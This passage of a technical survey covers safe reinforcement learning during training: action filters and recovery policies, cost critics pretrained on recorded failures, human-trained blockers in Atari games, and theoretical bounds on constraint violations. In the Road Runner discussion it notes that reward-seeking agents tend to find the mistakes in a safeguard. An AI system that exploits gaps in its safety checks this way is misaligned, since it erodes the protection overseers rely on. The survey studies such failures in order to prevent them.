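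Randomness causes a further problem, because this critic's estimate for each risky action leaves out the risk of any later ones. Suppose every step of a fast run has a 1% chance of putting the robot in a dead end, but the robot can otherwise always stop safely. With γ = 1, the critic's estimate for each step is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 allows every step. After 100 steps, the robot has a 63% chance of having entered a dead end. A critic for the two policies together would include the risk of the later steps. Zhang and colleagues use a small threshold to allow for randomness and critic errors, which reduces the problem but also makes the filter stricter.

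The comparison used five simulated navigation tasks, and each episode ended at the first violation. In the table, the first number is the total number of violations during training and the second is the final policy's average return. WCSAC is a Lagrangian method that penalizes the worst part of the cost distribution.

| Task | SAC, no constraint | WCSAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
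| StaticEnv | 1,642 / 2.8 | 1,453 / 2.9 | 311 / 2.8 | 119 / 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 / 17.4 | 1,451 / 19.0 | 92 / 7.5 | 86 / 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 / 12.6 | 5,739 / 7.8 | 408 / 1.2 | 236 / 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 / 16.7 | 6,199 / 18.7 | 1,006 / 1.8 | 786 / 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 / 17.0 | 10,825 / 1.1 | 546 / 7.0 | 706 / 7.0 |

Recovery RL had 81% to 98% fewer violations than the unconstrained agent, which is clearer evidence of its effect than the ratio. However, both recovery methods had already learned from a dataset with many failures, which are not included in the table. SAC and WCSAC had to discover the hazards during the run.

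DEA-RRL had fewer violations than Recovery RL on four tasks and more on DoggoGoal1. These differences are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues set different thresholds for the two methods to make them similarly safe. The returns are more informative. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, Recovery RL earned very little, while DEA-RRL's return was close to or above the unconstrained agent's.

Zhang and colleagues also added each filter and its recovery policy to a trained SAC policy. On CarGoal1, both filters lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 73% to about 3%. But Recovery RL's filter overrode the policy on 61% of steps and reduced its return from 16.7 to 0.1, while DEA-RRL's overrode it on 33% of steps and reduced its return to 8.2.

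Part of DEA-RRL's advantage may come from keeping its critic and recovery policy fixed during the run, rather than from which policy's risk the critic predicts. Fixing them lets the task policy learn under stable conditions. In Recovery RL, the critic and recovery policy both keep changing, so an action that the filter allowed earlier may trigger recovery later.

### Abrupt and gradual takeover

Even a fixed recovery policy can disrupt learning if it takes over abruptly. A leap, a lunge and a sprint may all exceed the risk threshold and cause the same step back. After relabelling, all three have the same outcome, so the task policy can't learn from the reward critic which was closest to acceptable. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and adds that the sudden change at the threshold makes values near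 it hard to learn.

One experiment used a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback controller always steered the cart to the centre, while the task was to hold it at the centre or 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. When control switched abruptly, the fallback controller intervened repeatedly in the two off-centre tasks. After about 20,000 steps, the interventions stopped becoming rarer and the reward critic's training error rose sharply. Because this critic estimates reward rather than risk, the experiment doesn't show that switching makes risk estimates worse.

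Their alternative, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) × task action + λ × fallback action

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 when the system is clearly safe and 0 at the boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (eᵖ − 1)

With p = 3, the fallback action has a weight of 0.18 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.73 at a margin of 0.1. The fallback controller has full control at the boundary. Mixing also reduces the random variation in the task policy's actions, so the agent explores less as it approaches danger. The algorithm learns p along with the policy. A higher p delays the intervention, which helps when the fallback controller works against the task.

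Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with SimplexRL, which switches abruptly to the same kind of fallback controller. The table gives average violations, apparently over all of training, and average returns for five seeds:

| Task | SAC, no safeguard: violations / return | SimplexRL: violations / return | AutoSafe: violations / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 74.4 / 479 | 0 / 385 | 0 / 478 |
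| Blood glucose control | 24.4 / −155 | 0 / −124 | 0 / −131 |
| Quadrotor | 2,437 / 0.6 | 50.0 / 17.5 | 0 / 741 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,896 / 602 | 0.2 / 1,881 | 0 / 2,015 |

AutoSafe had no violations, and SimplexRL had none on two tasks and almost none on a third. The main reason is the fallback controller, which engineers derive from a model of the system and certify before training starts. The margin comes from the same model, so neither method has to wait for a cost critic to become accurate. AutoSafe's gradual transition can explain only a small part of its lack of violations. It made a large difference only on the quadrotor, where SimplexRL hardly learned the task.

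Cao and colleagues didn't test Recovery RL, and mixing might work less well with a learned recovery policy. For example, if the task policy steers left around an obstacle and the recovery policy steers right, the average of their actions steers into it. Their derivation of λ assumes that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the task action and the fallback action, which excludes this case.

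### Fine-tuning real robots

Recent work on physical robots mostly trains the critic and the recovery policy beforehand, then uses them to protect a robot that is already partly competent. *SEVI*, whose filter also uses the critic's uncertainty, has the most informative hardware test. For each method, a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector in three separate three-hour sessions. Unsafe events were excessive contact force and entry into a forbidden zone near the circuit board.

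Without recovery, sessions averaged 56 unsafe events. Using an ordinary cost critic to trigger recovery reduced the average to 35, and using SEVI's critic reduced it to 32 when the filter relied only on the critic's risk estimate. When uncertainty could also trigger recovery, the average fell to 15. The final policy from that setup succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 66% to 71% for the other three setups.

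All the recovery methods used the same recovery policy, which had learned from 200 demonstrations by a person steering the robot out of trouble. The drop from 32 to 15 therefore comes from changing when recovery starts. As with the surgical robot, many of the preventable violations occurred where the risk estimate had missed the danger.

Better detection helped less on a simulated task in which a robot places a nut on a peg, where unsafe events fell from 358 with the ordinary critic to 310 with SEVI. The ordinary critic was barely better than chance at telling safe attempts from unsafe ones, while SEVI's was right about three quarters of the time, averaged over the two kinds. According to the SEVI paper, the method can't guarantee zero violations.

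*Failure-Aware RL* instead improves detection with a learned model of the environment, which predicts the next few steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures. In simulation, replacing this model with Recovery RL's critic increased failed episodes on all four tasks, in one case from 879 to 1,687. The full method still had 879 to 3,393 failed episodes per task.

On a real Franka arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with the same fine-tuning algorithm without recovery, over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks. For each task, a person first spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the robot through examples of success, recovery and failure. The recovery policy then stayed fixed during fine-tuning, because the robot would have failed too rarely to improve it.

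Someone may still have to supervise the robot. According to *UniIntervene* (2026), which also uses learned recovery during real-world training, people remain important for rare or unfamiliar failures that the recovery policy can't resolve.

*Recova* (2026) uses the word "recovery" for what happens after a failure. Its robot tries to restore the scene and resume the task, and asks a person for a demonstration if it has no suitable skill. On one task, the need for human intervention fell from 87.5% to 0% over four rounds of data collection. Such skills save a person from having to pick up a dropped object, but they don't prevent the drop, so they can reduce supervision without reducing violations.

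## Training the cost critic on data collected beforehand

Recovery RL and DEA-RRL both began their runs with a critic that had already learned from recorded failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that an agent has to fail a few times to learn what failure is, but those failures can happen before the run, in a setting where they do less harm. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simulator, a slow-moving robot, or a session with a person present. Records of past incidents, such as car accidents, can also serve as data.

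Pretraining reduces the total number of failures only if it prevents more failures than data collection causes. Suppose it takes 500 failures to collect the data, and the pretrained critic then cuts the failures in each new task from 400 to 20. The total rises from 400 to 520 for a single task, but falls from 4,000 to 700 for ten tasks that share the data. For a single task, pretraining is worthwhile only if failures during data collection are less harmful than failures during the task.

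### Learning an easier task first

SQRL, an algorithm by Srinivasan and colleagues, trains an agent in two phases. During pretraining, the agent learns an easier version of its task and is allowed to fail, while the algorithm trains a policy and a cost critic together. During fine-tuning, the agent starts from that policy and learns the real task, while the critic filters every action. The policy update also penalizes predicted risk through a Lagrange multiplier.

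In the pretraining phase, the agent looks for actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, because their outcomes reveal the most about the boundary between safe and unsafe. The designer also uses this phase to choose the threshold and the critic's discount factor, since testing values on the real task would be unsafe. With the default threshold of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.7, even a perfect critic blocks an action that makes a fall certain only if the fall is at most six steps away.

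The critic needs examples of danger, which Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, collects by running some episodes with the filter switched on. It trains the critic only on those episodes. Without the filter, the robot might take a careful step early in pretraining, then lunge at random and fall. A critic trained on that episode may rate the careful step as dangerous, although the filter would have blocked the lunge.

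The implementation departs from this idea by drawing the next action in the critic's bootstrapped target from the unfiltered policy. It does this because the critic was too pessimistic at the start of training and rejected most safe actions. The critic therefore estimates the risk of continuing without the filter, which is normally higher than the risk with it. Using recent filtered episodes still concentrates the data on states that the filtered policy visits, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that this improved the estimates.

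They tested SQRL on three simulated problems:

- An agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route.
- A four-legged robot, Minitaur, learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then has to reach 0.4 without falling.
- A robot hand learns to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then has to rotate it half as far again without dropping it.

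During fine-tuning, the agent fell into the lava in 1% of episodes, and the Minitaur robot fell over in about 5%. Minitaur fell about three times as often when trained with the same two phases but no cost critic. The robot hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but it did the task better without the critic, which sometimes made it too cautious.

The 5% excludes Minitaur's falls during pretraining, which lasted 500,000 steps, as long as fine-tuning. Both agents were pretrained, so the comparison still shows that the critic contributes something beyond a good starting policy.

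The paper is inconsistent about whether the critic keeps learning during fine-tuning. The pseudocode for that phase never updates it, and the safety proof relies on what the critic learned beforehand. But the related work section describes a safety layer that adapts alongside the policy, and an appendix compares versions with and without online training of the critic. According to the appendix, online training gave a much higher reward because it made the critic less pessimistic. The reported failure rates could therefore come from a critic that was still learning.

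### Recorded collisions and how many the critic needs

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected data for Recovery RL by causing violations on purpose. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block-lifting tasks, they used a simple controller to move the gripper towards the red block, and they added random noise near the block to make toppling likely. The data don't have to show the agent doing the task well, so one could also use failures from other tasks in the same environment.

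The table shows how many transitions (records of a single step) the critic received before each task:

| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
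| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

On the surgical robot, the violations in the data were real contacts with the plastic obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues don't count them among the violations they report for Recovery RL. Leaving them out favours Recovery RL over the unconstrained agent, which had no such data, but not over the Lagrangian method, which had the same pretrained critic. Even 649 examples didn't cover every danger, since the critic failed to detect the danger each time the robot later violated the constraint.

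Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much pretraining matters by removing parts of the algorithm on the Object Extraction task. Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining, but only slightly worse without updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task. They removed pretraining from the critic and the recovery policy together, so the experiment doesn't show which needs it more.

Online updates probably matter less here because the data came from the same environment as the task. The blocks toppled for the same reasons in both phases, so the critic needed little correction. Minitaur's critic, by contrast, had been trained on a slower gait than the task required.

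Recovery RL still performed well on Object Extraction when the critic's pretraining data was cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and got significantly worse only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller dataset had the same share of violations, it contained about 18. A person could stage that many in an afternoon, but the task has only one main kind of failure, toppling a block. A robot that can fail in many ways would presumably need examples of most of them.

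Bharadhwaj and colleagues also used 1,000 samples when they tested their conservative critic with data collected beforehand. In the car navigation task, they labelled each sample safe or unsafe depending on whether the car was inside a trap. Every method they compared had fewer failures with this data, and the conservative critic appeared to benefit most, although the paper shows this only in plots.

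These labels mark a state as unsafe as soon as the car is in a trap, whereas the agent's usual failure signal comes only after 25 steps inside traps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the earlier warning, and an agent might benefit in the same way if it received that warning during the task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a continuous safety signal separately and describe that setting as strictly easier.

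### Learning safe skills from a million labelled steps

A dataset is more valuable if it also helps with tasks it wasn't collected for. In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) built 40 simulated tasks based on the board game Operation, in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. A scripted controller with added noise produced a million steps of data across these tasks. The labels on each step recorded whether the arm touched the container and whether the attempt succeeded.

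SAFER uses the data to restrict the policy's actions instead of training a cost critic. The policy picks a point in an abstract space, and a neural network translates that point into a motor command. The main part of the network's training objective is to maximize

log p(safe action) − λ log p(unsafe action)

where p is the probability that the network gives an action in the current situation and λ sets the weight of the unsafe examples. The network also receives a summary of recent camera images, which helps it work out what is dangerous in the current task. Points near the centre of the abstract space correspond to the most probable commands, so the designer limits how far from the centre the policy may go. In the experiments, the limit allowed at most 15% of the actions to be unsafe, according to the data.

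Slack and colleagues included unsafe examples because earlier methods had left them out. PARROT, for instance, learns only which actions are useful. A network trained only on good behaviour can still give high probabilities to actions unlike any in its data, and PARROT did this with many unsafe actions.

The following results are for six of the more complex tasks, with 50,000 steps of training on each. The first number is the total number of violations and the second is the success rate:

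| Task | SAC, no earlier data | PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 / 0% | 6,332 / 0% | 610 / 21% |
| 2 | 876 / 0% | 307 / 13% | 51 / 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 / 0% | 13 / 26% | 10 / 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 / 0% | 541 / 16% | 455 / 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 / 0% | 2,414 / 34% | 1,707 / 54% |
| 6 | 756 / 2% | 932 / 6% | 7 / 83% |

Over the six tasks, SAFER had 71% fewer violations than SAC. PARROT had slightly more than SAC, mostly because of Task 1. So earlier data can make an agent less safe if the data contain no examples of what to avoid. SAFER's advantage over PARROT is within the variation between runs on Tasks 3 and 4, and SAFER still had a violation about every 29 steps on Task 5.

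SAFER doesn't need a safety signal in the new task, which helps if nobody can detect violations there automatically. But it also can't learn from the violations it commits, because the network stays fixed and the policy learns only from reward. Slack and colleagues point out that the method needs a large enough, well-labelled dataset, and that unsafe examples may be hard to get if there are no earlier failures to use and no way to simulate them.

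### A safe guide for a new policy

A designer can also transfer a whole policy. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a policy called the guide in a controlled environment where violations are acceptable. They train it without information about the later task, rewarding it for the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to cover a lot of ground while keeping its cost below the limit. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help.

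The student earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would probably choose. The weight of this bonus is the Lagrange multiplier, so it shrinks as the student becomes safe. The guide can also take control from the student. In the control-switch version, the student starts each episode, and after the first unsafe event the guide acts until the episode ends.

On three simulated navigation tasks with ten runs each, control-switch was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on the new task. A version that used the guide at random, with gradually decreasing probability, exceeded the limit on two tasks. A student that imitated the guide but collected all the data itself exceeded the limit early in training on the simplest task. These results don't include violations during the guide's own training.

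Control-switch reacts only after the first unsafe event, so it suits a limit on average cost. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, one unsafe step before the switch is acceptable. For a robot that breaks when it falls, the guide would take over too late.

Yang and colleagues also pretrained two ordinary constrained algorithms on the guide's objective, then trained them on the real task. The pretraining didn't make them safer, and may have made them less safe. A policy that starts out safe can quickly become unsafe when a new reward changes it. The Minitaur results fit this explanation. Without a critic to filter its actions, the robot fell about three times as often, even though it kept its pretrained policy. In both studies, the agent was safer with a safeguard active throughout the new task than with a safe starting policy alone.

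The guide's safety carries over only if its training environment includes everything that affects cost. The environment can leave out the goal's position, for example, but if two situations give the guide the same input, each action must have the same expected future cost in both. A simulator with inaccurate friction would break this assumption.

### Dangers missing from the data

SQRL's safety proof similarly assumes that the pretraining data cover all the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning. This is hard to satisfy because the agent is fine-tuned to learn something new. For example, data from a robot that has only walked slowly will include few of the postures it passes through at higher speeds.

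Gaps in the data can cause most of the violations even if the agent rarely enters states the data doesn't cover. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 dangerous actions during a task, 900 in states the data covers and 100 in states it doesn't. If the critic misses 5% of the dangerous actions in covered states and 80% in uncovered ones, it lets through 45 in covered states and 80 in uncovered ones. The uncovered states account for a tenth of the dangerous proposals but nearly two thirds of the violations.

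In such cases, the critic also tends to underestimate costs if its target includes the minimum over all actions in the next state, as in the ideal version of DEA-RRL. The estimate for an action missing from the data is largely accidental, and taking the minimum tends to select estimates that are too low. According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), this causes the critic to underestimate hazards when it learns only from stored data. With a fixed dataset, the agent never tries the underestimated action, so nothing corrects the estimate.

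Training for longer on the same data doesn't add the missing examples. In one experiment in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the cost critic was trained for 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual number of steps, and violations increased only slightly. This suggests that undertraining the critic does little harm, but the experiment didn't vary which states the data covered.

Changes in the environment have a similar effect to missing data. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by increasing the friction under Minitaur's feet by 25% after pretraining, and report that SQRL still worked. But the change was mild, and higher friction doesn't necessarily introduce a new way to fall. Adding a glass door to a building where the robot had trained only around solid walls would be a harder test.

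### Correcting the estimates before the agent acts

If a pretrained critic is wrong at the start of the task, the algorithm can try to correct it before the agent acts. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and Deng (2024) found that methods for moving from stored data to online learning, which work well for ordinary reinforcement learning, work poorly when there is a cost constraint. They identified two causes.

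One problem with training the critics on stored data is that their initial value estimates are wrong for online training. Algorithms for stored data optimize a different objective from online ones, typically discouraging actions that the data don't contain, and the data may also include very few costs. Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, therefore adjusts the critics to the online objective before fine-tuning, in a step called value pre-alignment.

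The other cause is that the Lagrange multiplier doesn't fit the new policy. Suppose the task requires a penalty of 2 per unit of predicted cost, and the algorithm can change the multiplier by 0.05 per episode. If the multiplier starts at 0, the penalty is too small for the first 40 episodes, even if the critic is perfect. If it starts at 5, the agent is too cautious for the first 60. Marvel adjusts the multiplier with an adaptive version of the PID controller that Stooke and colleagues used, so that the multiplier can reach a suitable value faster.

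Chen and colleagues report that Marvel outperformed related methods. Pre-alignment addresses estimates that are wrong because the objective has changed, but it can't add knowledge about dangers that are missing from both the data and the critic, so the agent still has to discover the glass door.

A bootstrapped critic's estimates can also become outdated when the policy changes, because the critic predicts the risk of the policies it learned from until it is retrained. Failure-Aware RL, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids this by using a pretrained environment model, whose forecast changes as soon as the policy does. This may be one reason why the model led to fewer failures than Recovery RL's critic. The model can still be wrong in states missing from its data.

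### A person who blocks the first mistakes

All these methods learn from real or simulated failures. A person watching the agent can provide labels without any failures, by recognizing a dangerous action and stopping it in time. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers.

For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The system recorded every state and action, and whether the person had blocked the action. A neural network called the Blocker was then trained to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

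The Blocker is simpler than a cost critic. It predicts whether a person would block the current action, so it relies on that person's judgement instead of a forecast of future costs and needs no bootstrapping. To avoid missing catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues set its threshold low, which also blocked many harmless actions. They could then raise the threshold until the agent was able to learn the game.

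Since dying in an Atari game harms nobody, they had to decide what would count as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with human oversight, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

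Without oversight, the agent had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it had none in Pong or Space Invaders at any point in training, including the first minutes, when a learned critic is least reliable.

In Road Runner, deaths became 50 times rarer but didn't stop. At that rate, an agent that played for 100 million frames would still die about 10,000 times. The game has many ways to die, and the agent found situations in which the Blocker failed to detect the danger. As with the action filters, an agent that keeps looking for reward will tend to find the safeguard's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes.

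They also tested whether the agent could do without the Blocker once it had learned from the penalties. In Pong, an agent trained under human oversight kept training with a penalty for catastrophes larger than anything it could earn in an episode, but with nothing blocking its actions. It never stopped causing catastrophes for good, because after avoiding them for a while it forgot how bad they were and had to cause more to relearn this. The Blocker doesn't have this problem because it stays fixed. In Pong, it also worked for agents with other learning algorithms, and even for one that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

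In these tests, a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment, but many real failures can't be prevented that late. A person watching a robot, for example, would have to recognize the leap that leads to a fall, because once the robot has tipped past its balance point, blocking its actions may no longer prevent it. The environment must also be slow enough for a person to react, or be slowed down.

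The greatest obstacle is the amount of human time required. Suppose the Blocker needs 2,000 examples of blocked actions. A person would have to watch for 33 hours if the agent attempts a catastrophe once a minute, and for more than five years if it attempts one a day. The penalties increase this time because the agent learns from them to make fewer attempts. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their approach would take years of human time for some other Atari games.

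More recent work tries to learn more from each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The agent then learns to avoid situations where a person steps in, even if the person's correction wasn't especially good. *UniIntervene++* itself trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy. This agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand control back, and a person can still override it.

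## What can be proved about the number of violations

How much anyone can prove about training violations depends on what the agent knows before it starts. No algorithm can both explore and guarantee zero failures if the agent has only a failure signal, but some algorithms can guarantee that they stay within the constraint if it has a safe policy or a model of the danger. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker prevented every catastrophe in two Atari games, but they had no proof that it would, and it sometimes failed in a third game.

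### Two doors and one pit

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors, and there is a pit behind one of them. The only information it gets about the pit's location is a failure signal if it falls in, so its first choice can't depend on where the pit is. If it picks the left door with probability p, it fails with probability p when the pit is on the left and 1 − p when the pit is on the right. One of these is at least 0.5, so no algorithm can guarantee a failure probability below 0.5.

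An agent that knows one harmless action, such as standing still, can avoid all failures by never doing anything else. Suppose its only other action is a leap, which earns a large reward in one possible world and always ends in a fall in another. Until the agent leaps, its experience is the same in both worlds, so the probability q that it ever leaps is also the same. It therefore falls with probability q in the dangerous world and misses the reward with probability 1 − q in the harmless one. These probabilities add up to 1, and a better critic can't lower that total, because no data distinguish the worlds before the first leap.

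This is why Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider zero failures impossible for an agent that learns online from a binary signal. The argument fails if the agent has knowledge, such as the smoothness assumption behind safe-set expansion, that connects the leap to actions it has already tried.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

When an action fails only some of the time, one safe trial proves little. If the risk per trial is p, the probability that n independent trials all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest risk that n safe trials can't rule out with 95% confidence:

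p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent trials without a violation, we can be 95% confident that the risk of a violation per trial is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred safe trials show only that the risk is below about 3%, and confirming a risk below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation.

Those trials are dangerous. If the true risk is 0.001, the agent has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the risk is 0.0001, the chance is still 26%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the agent would need about 4,700 trials in total to bring it down to 0.001.

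The count of safe episodes also restarts whenever the policy changes, because the old policy's record doesn't bound the new policy's risk. If an agent updates its policy every 30 episodes, the data can show at best that each policy fails in less than about 10% of episodes. Being 95% confident about 100 policies at once takes more data, about 7,600 safe episodes per policy if the risk must be below 0.001.

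### Failures that grow with the square root of time

An agent that can't avoid failing may still fail less and less often. Theorem 3 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues states that the total number of failures in the first T time steps is of order

√( |S| |A| T )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, which the paper doesn't calculate.

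With 100 states, 4 actions and a constant of 1, the bound is 20,000 failures after a million steps and 40,000 after four million. The bound on the average failure rate therefore falls from 2% of steps to 1%, even as the bound on the total grows. The bound can still be uninformative when episodes are long, because a failure ends the episode. If episodes last 100 steps on average, a million steps contain only 10,000 episodes and so at most 10,000 failures. The bound drops below the number of episodes only after four million steps.

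The proof assumes one episode per policy update and adds up the bound from Theorem 1 over all the policies. Part of the sum comes from χ, the acceptable probability of failure. With the constant χ of 0.03 from the main experiments, this part would be 300 failures in 10,000 episodes and 30,000 in a million. Theorem 3 requires χ to shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of updates so far. If χ is exactly 1/√t, this part falls to about 200 and 2,000 failures. But by the millionth episode, the acceptable probability of failure is only one in a thousand, and a stricter χ already slowed learning in the experiments.

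The sum also includes the sampling error. In the proof, this error shrinks as the agent revisits each pair of state and action, so the argument requires a finite number of pairs. But the robots in the experiments have continuous states. Dividing each of the four-legged robot's 18 degrees of freedom into ten ranges would give 10¹⁸ states, even before counting speeds. The bound would then exceed the number of time steps for at least the first 10¹⁸ steps.

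The proof also drops the slack term from Theorem 1 by assuming that the critic's overestimate cancels it, although in the worst case the overestimate is far too small. If even 0.01 of the slack remains in each episode, the bound grows by another 10,000 failures per million episodes, so it grows linearly with the number of episodes instead of with the square root. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't cover the neural-network algorithm that Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested.

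### Good episodes that offset bad ones

An algorithm can make better use of its data by learning a model of the environment. A policy's failure rate changes with every update, but the transition probabilities don't, so the agent can use old data to estimate the cost of a policy it has never run.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse this approach for an agent that knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Their algorithm OptCMDP counts how often each action has led to each next state, then runs the policy that does best under the most favourable model consistent with those counts. This optimism makes the agent try actions it knows little about, including some that break the constraint.

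They bound two totals over K episodes. One is the regret, which is the reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy. The other is the violation,

Σ max( 0, V_k − d )

where V_k is the expected cost of the policy in episode k and d is the cost limit. Both grow in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors.

Efroni and colleagues also analyse two Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation. For these they could bound only the plain sum of V_k − d, in which episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Suppose the limit is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 45 and 5 for 1,000 episodes. The plain sum is 0, but the episodes above the limit exceed it by 10,000 in total. Lagrangian methods are prone to this kind of oscillation. Offsetting may be acceptable for a fuel budget, but not for damage to a robot, which a later safe episode doesn't undo.

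The same problem affects a result that sounds stronger. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent's total violation can stay below a constant however long it trains. The algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, must be given a cost c₀ below the limit that some policy achieves, but not the policy itself. It tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks over time.

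Liu and colleagues use the plain sum here, and their proof relies on episodes below the cost limit offsetting episodes above it. Errors in the cost estimates can add a violation of order √K, and the safety margins subtract an amount of the same order. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the total violation in the episodes that exceed the limit, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in the initial episodes.

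The constant is also very large. For a problem with three states, two actions, six steps per episode, a limit of 3 and a safe policy with a cost of 0.6, the paper's formulas give a main term of about 115 million units of cost at 99% confidence. An agent that incurred the highest possible cost in every episode would need 38 million episodes to exceed the limit by that much in total.

Counting only the bad episodes still leaves out some of the harm, because V_k is an average. A policy that exactly meets a limit of one fall per hundred episodes has zero violation by either measure. Most proofs of "zero violations" are about expected cost, so they permit such falls.

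### Exploring from a safe baseline policy

An agent that starts with a safe baseline policy can keep every later policy within an expected-cost limit, with high probability. This is consistent with the example of the leap. If the baseline never falls and the limit is one fall per hundred episodes, the agent can leap in a randomly chosen 1% of episodes and satisfy the constraint even if every leap ends in a fall. The difference between the limit and the baseline's expected cost is how much expected cost the agent can add by experimenting. If the limit is zero, it can't add any, and these theorems don't apply.

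Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts by running the baseline and estimating costs and transitions from the data. It adds a penalty to each estimated cost. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. The algorithm keeps running the baseline until the baseline's penalized cost is comfortably below the limit. After that, it can choose any policy whose penalized cost is within the limit. Because the penalty discourages exploration, the algorithm also adds a reward bonus for rarely tried actions.

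*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) keeps the penalty and the bonus but also plans with the most favourable model that fits the data, as OptCMDP does. The table compares the guarantees for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The regret column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Known about safe policies in advance | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
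| OptCMDP | Only that one exists | Grows with √K | H² √(S³AK) |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost c₀ of a safe policy | Below a constant, with offsetting | H³ √(S³AK) / (d − c₀) |
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost c₀ | 0, with high probability | H³ √(S³AK) / (d − c₀) |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its cost c₀ | 0, with high probability | H³ S √(AK) / (d − c₀) |

(The regret for OptCMDP is Liu and colleagues' version. Bura and colleagues give one that is smaller by a factor of √S.)

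Avoiding all violations reduces reward, especially if the baseline is barely safe. Halving the gap d − c₀ doubles the regret bound and roughly quadruples the bound on how long DOPE has to run the baseline. In one of Bura and colleagues' test problems, a device streams media and may use a fast but costly service for an average of up to 5 steps out of 10. The baseline uses it for only 1. With 21 possible buffer lengths, DOPE's regret bound after a million episodes is 7.4 million, when the largest possible regret is 10 million, so even then the theorem guarantees very little about reward.

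In experiments with 20 runs on each of two problems, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the cost limit, while OptCMDP exceeded it substantially. DOPE's regret soon slowed to square-root growth, but OptPess-LP ran its baseline policy for so long that its regret kept growing linearly on the streaming problem.

The formulas suggest why. The other test problem has the same three states, two actions and six steps as the earlier calculation. With a million planned episodes and δ = 0.01, OptPess-LP must run the baseline for at least 230,000 episodes. The condition in DOPE's proof could hold after about 8,000, because DOPE's penalty for uncertain transitions shrinks much faster when the transitions are predictable.

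Bura and colleagues also found that less conservative baselines led to somewhat lower regret, although the bound gets worse as the baseline's cost approaches the limit. Less conservative baselines probably help because they earn more reward while the agent has to rely on them.

### Safe updates without a table

These algorithms store a count for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous states. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust a policy's parameters directly. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, starts from a safe policy and is designed to keep it safe after every update, so that training can stop at any time.

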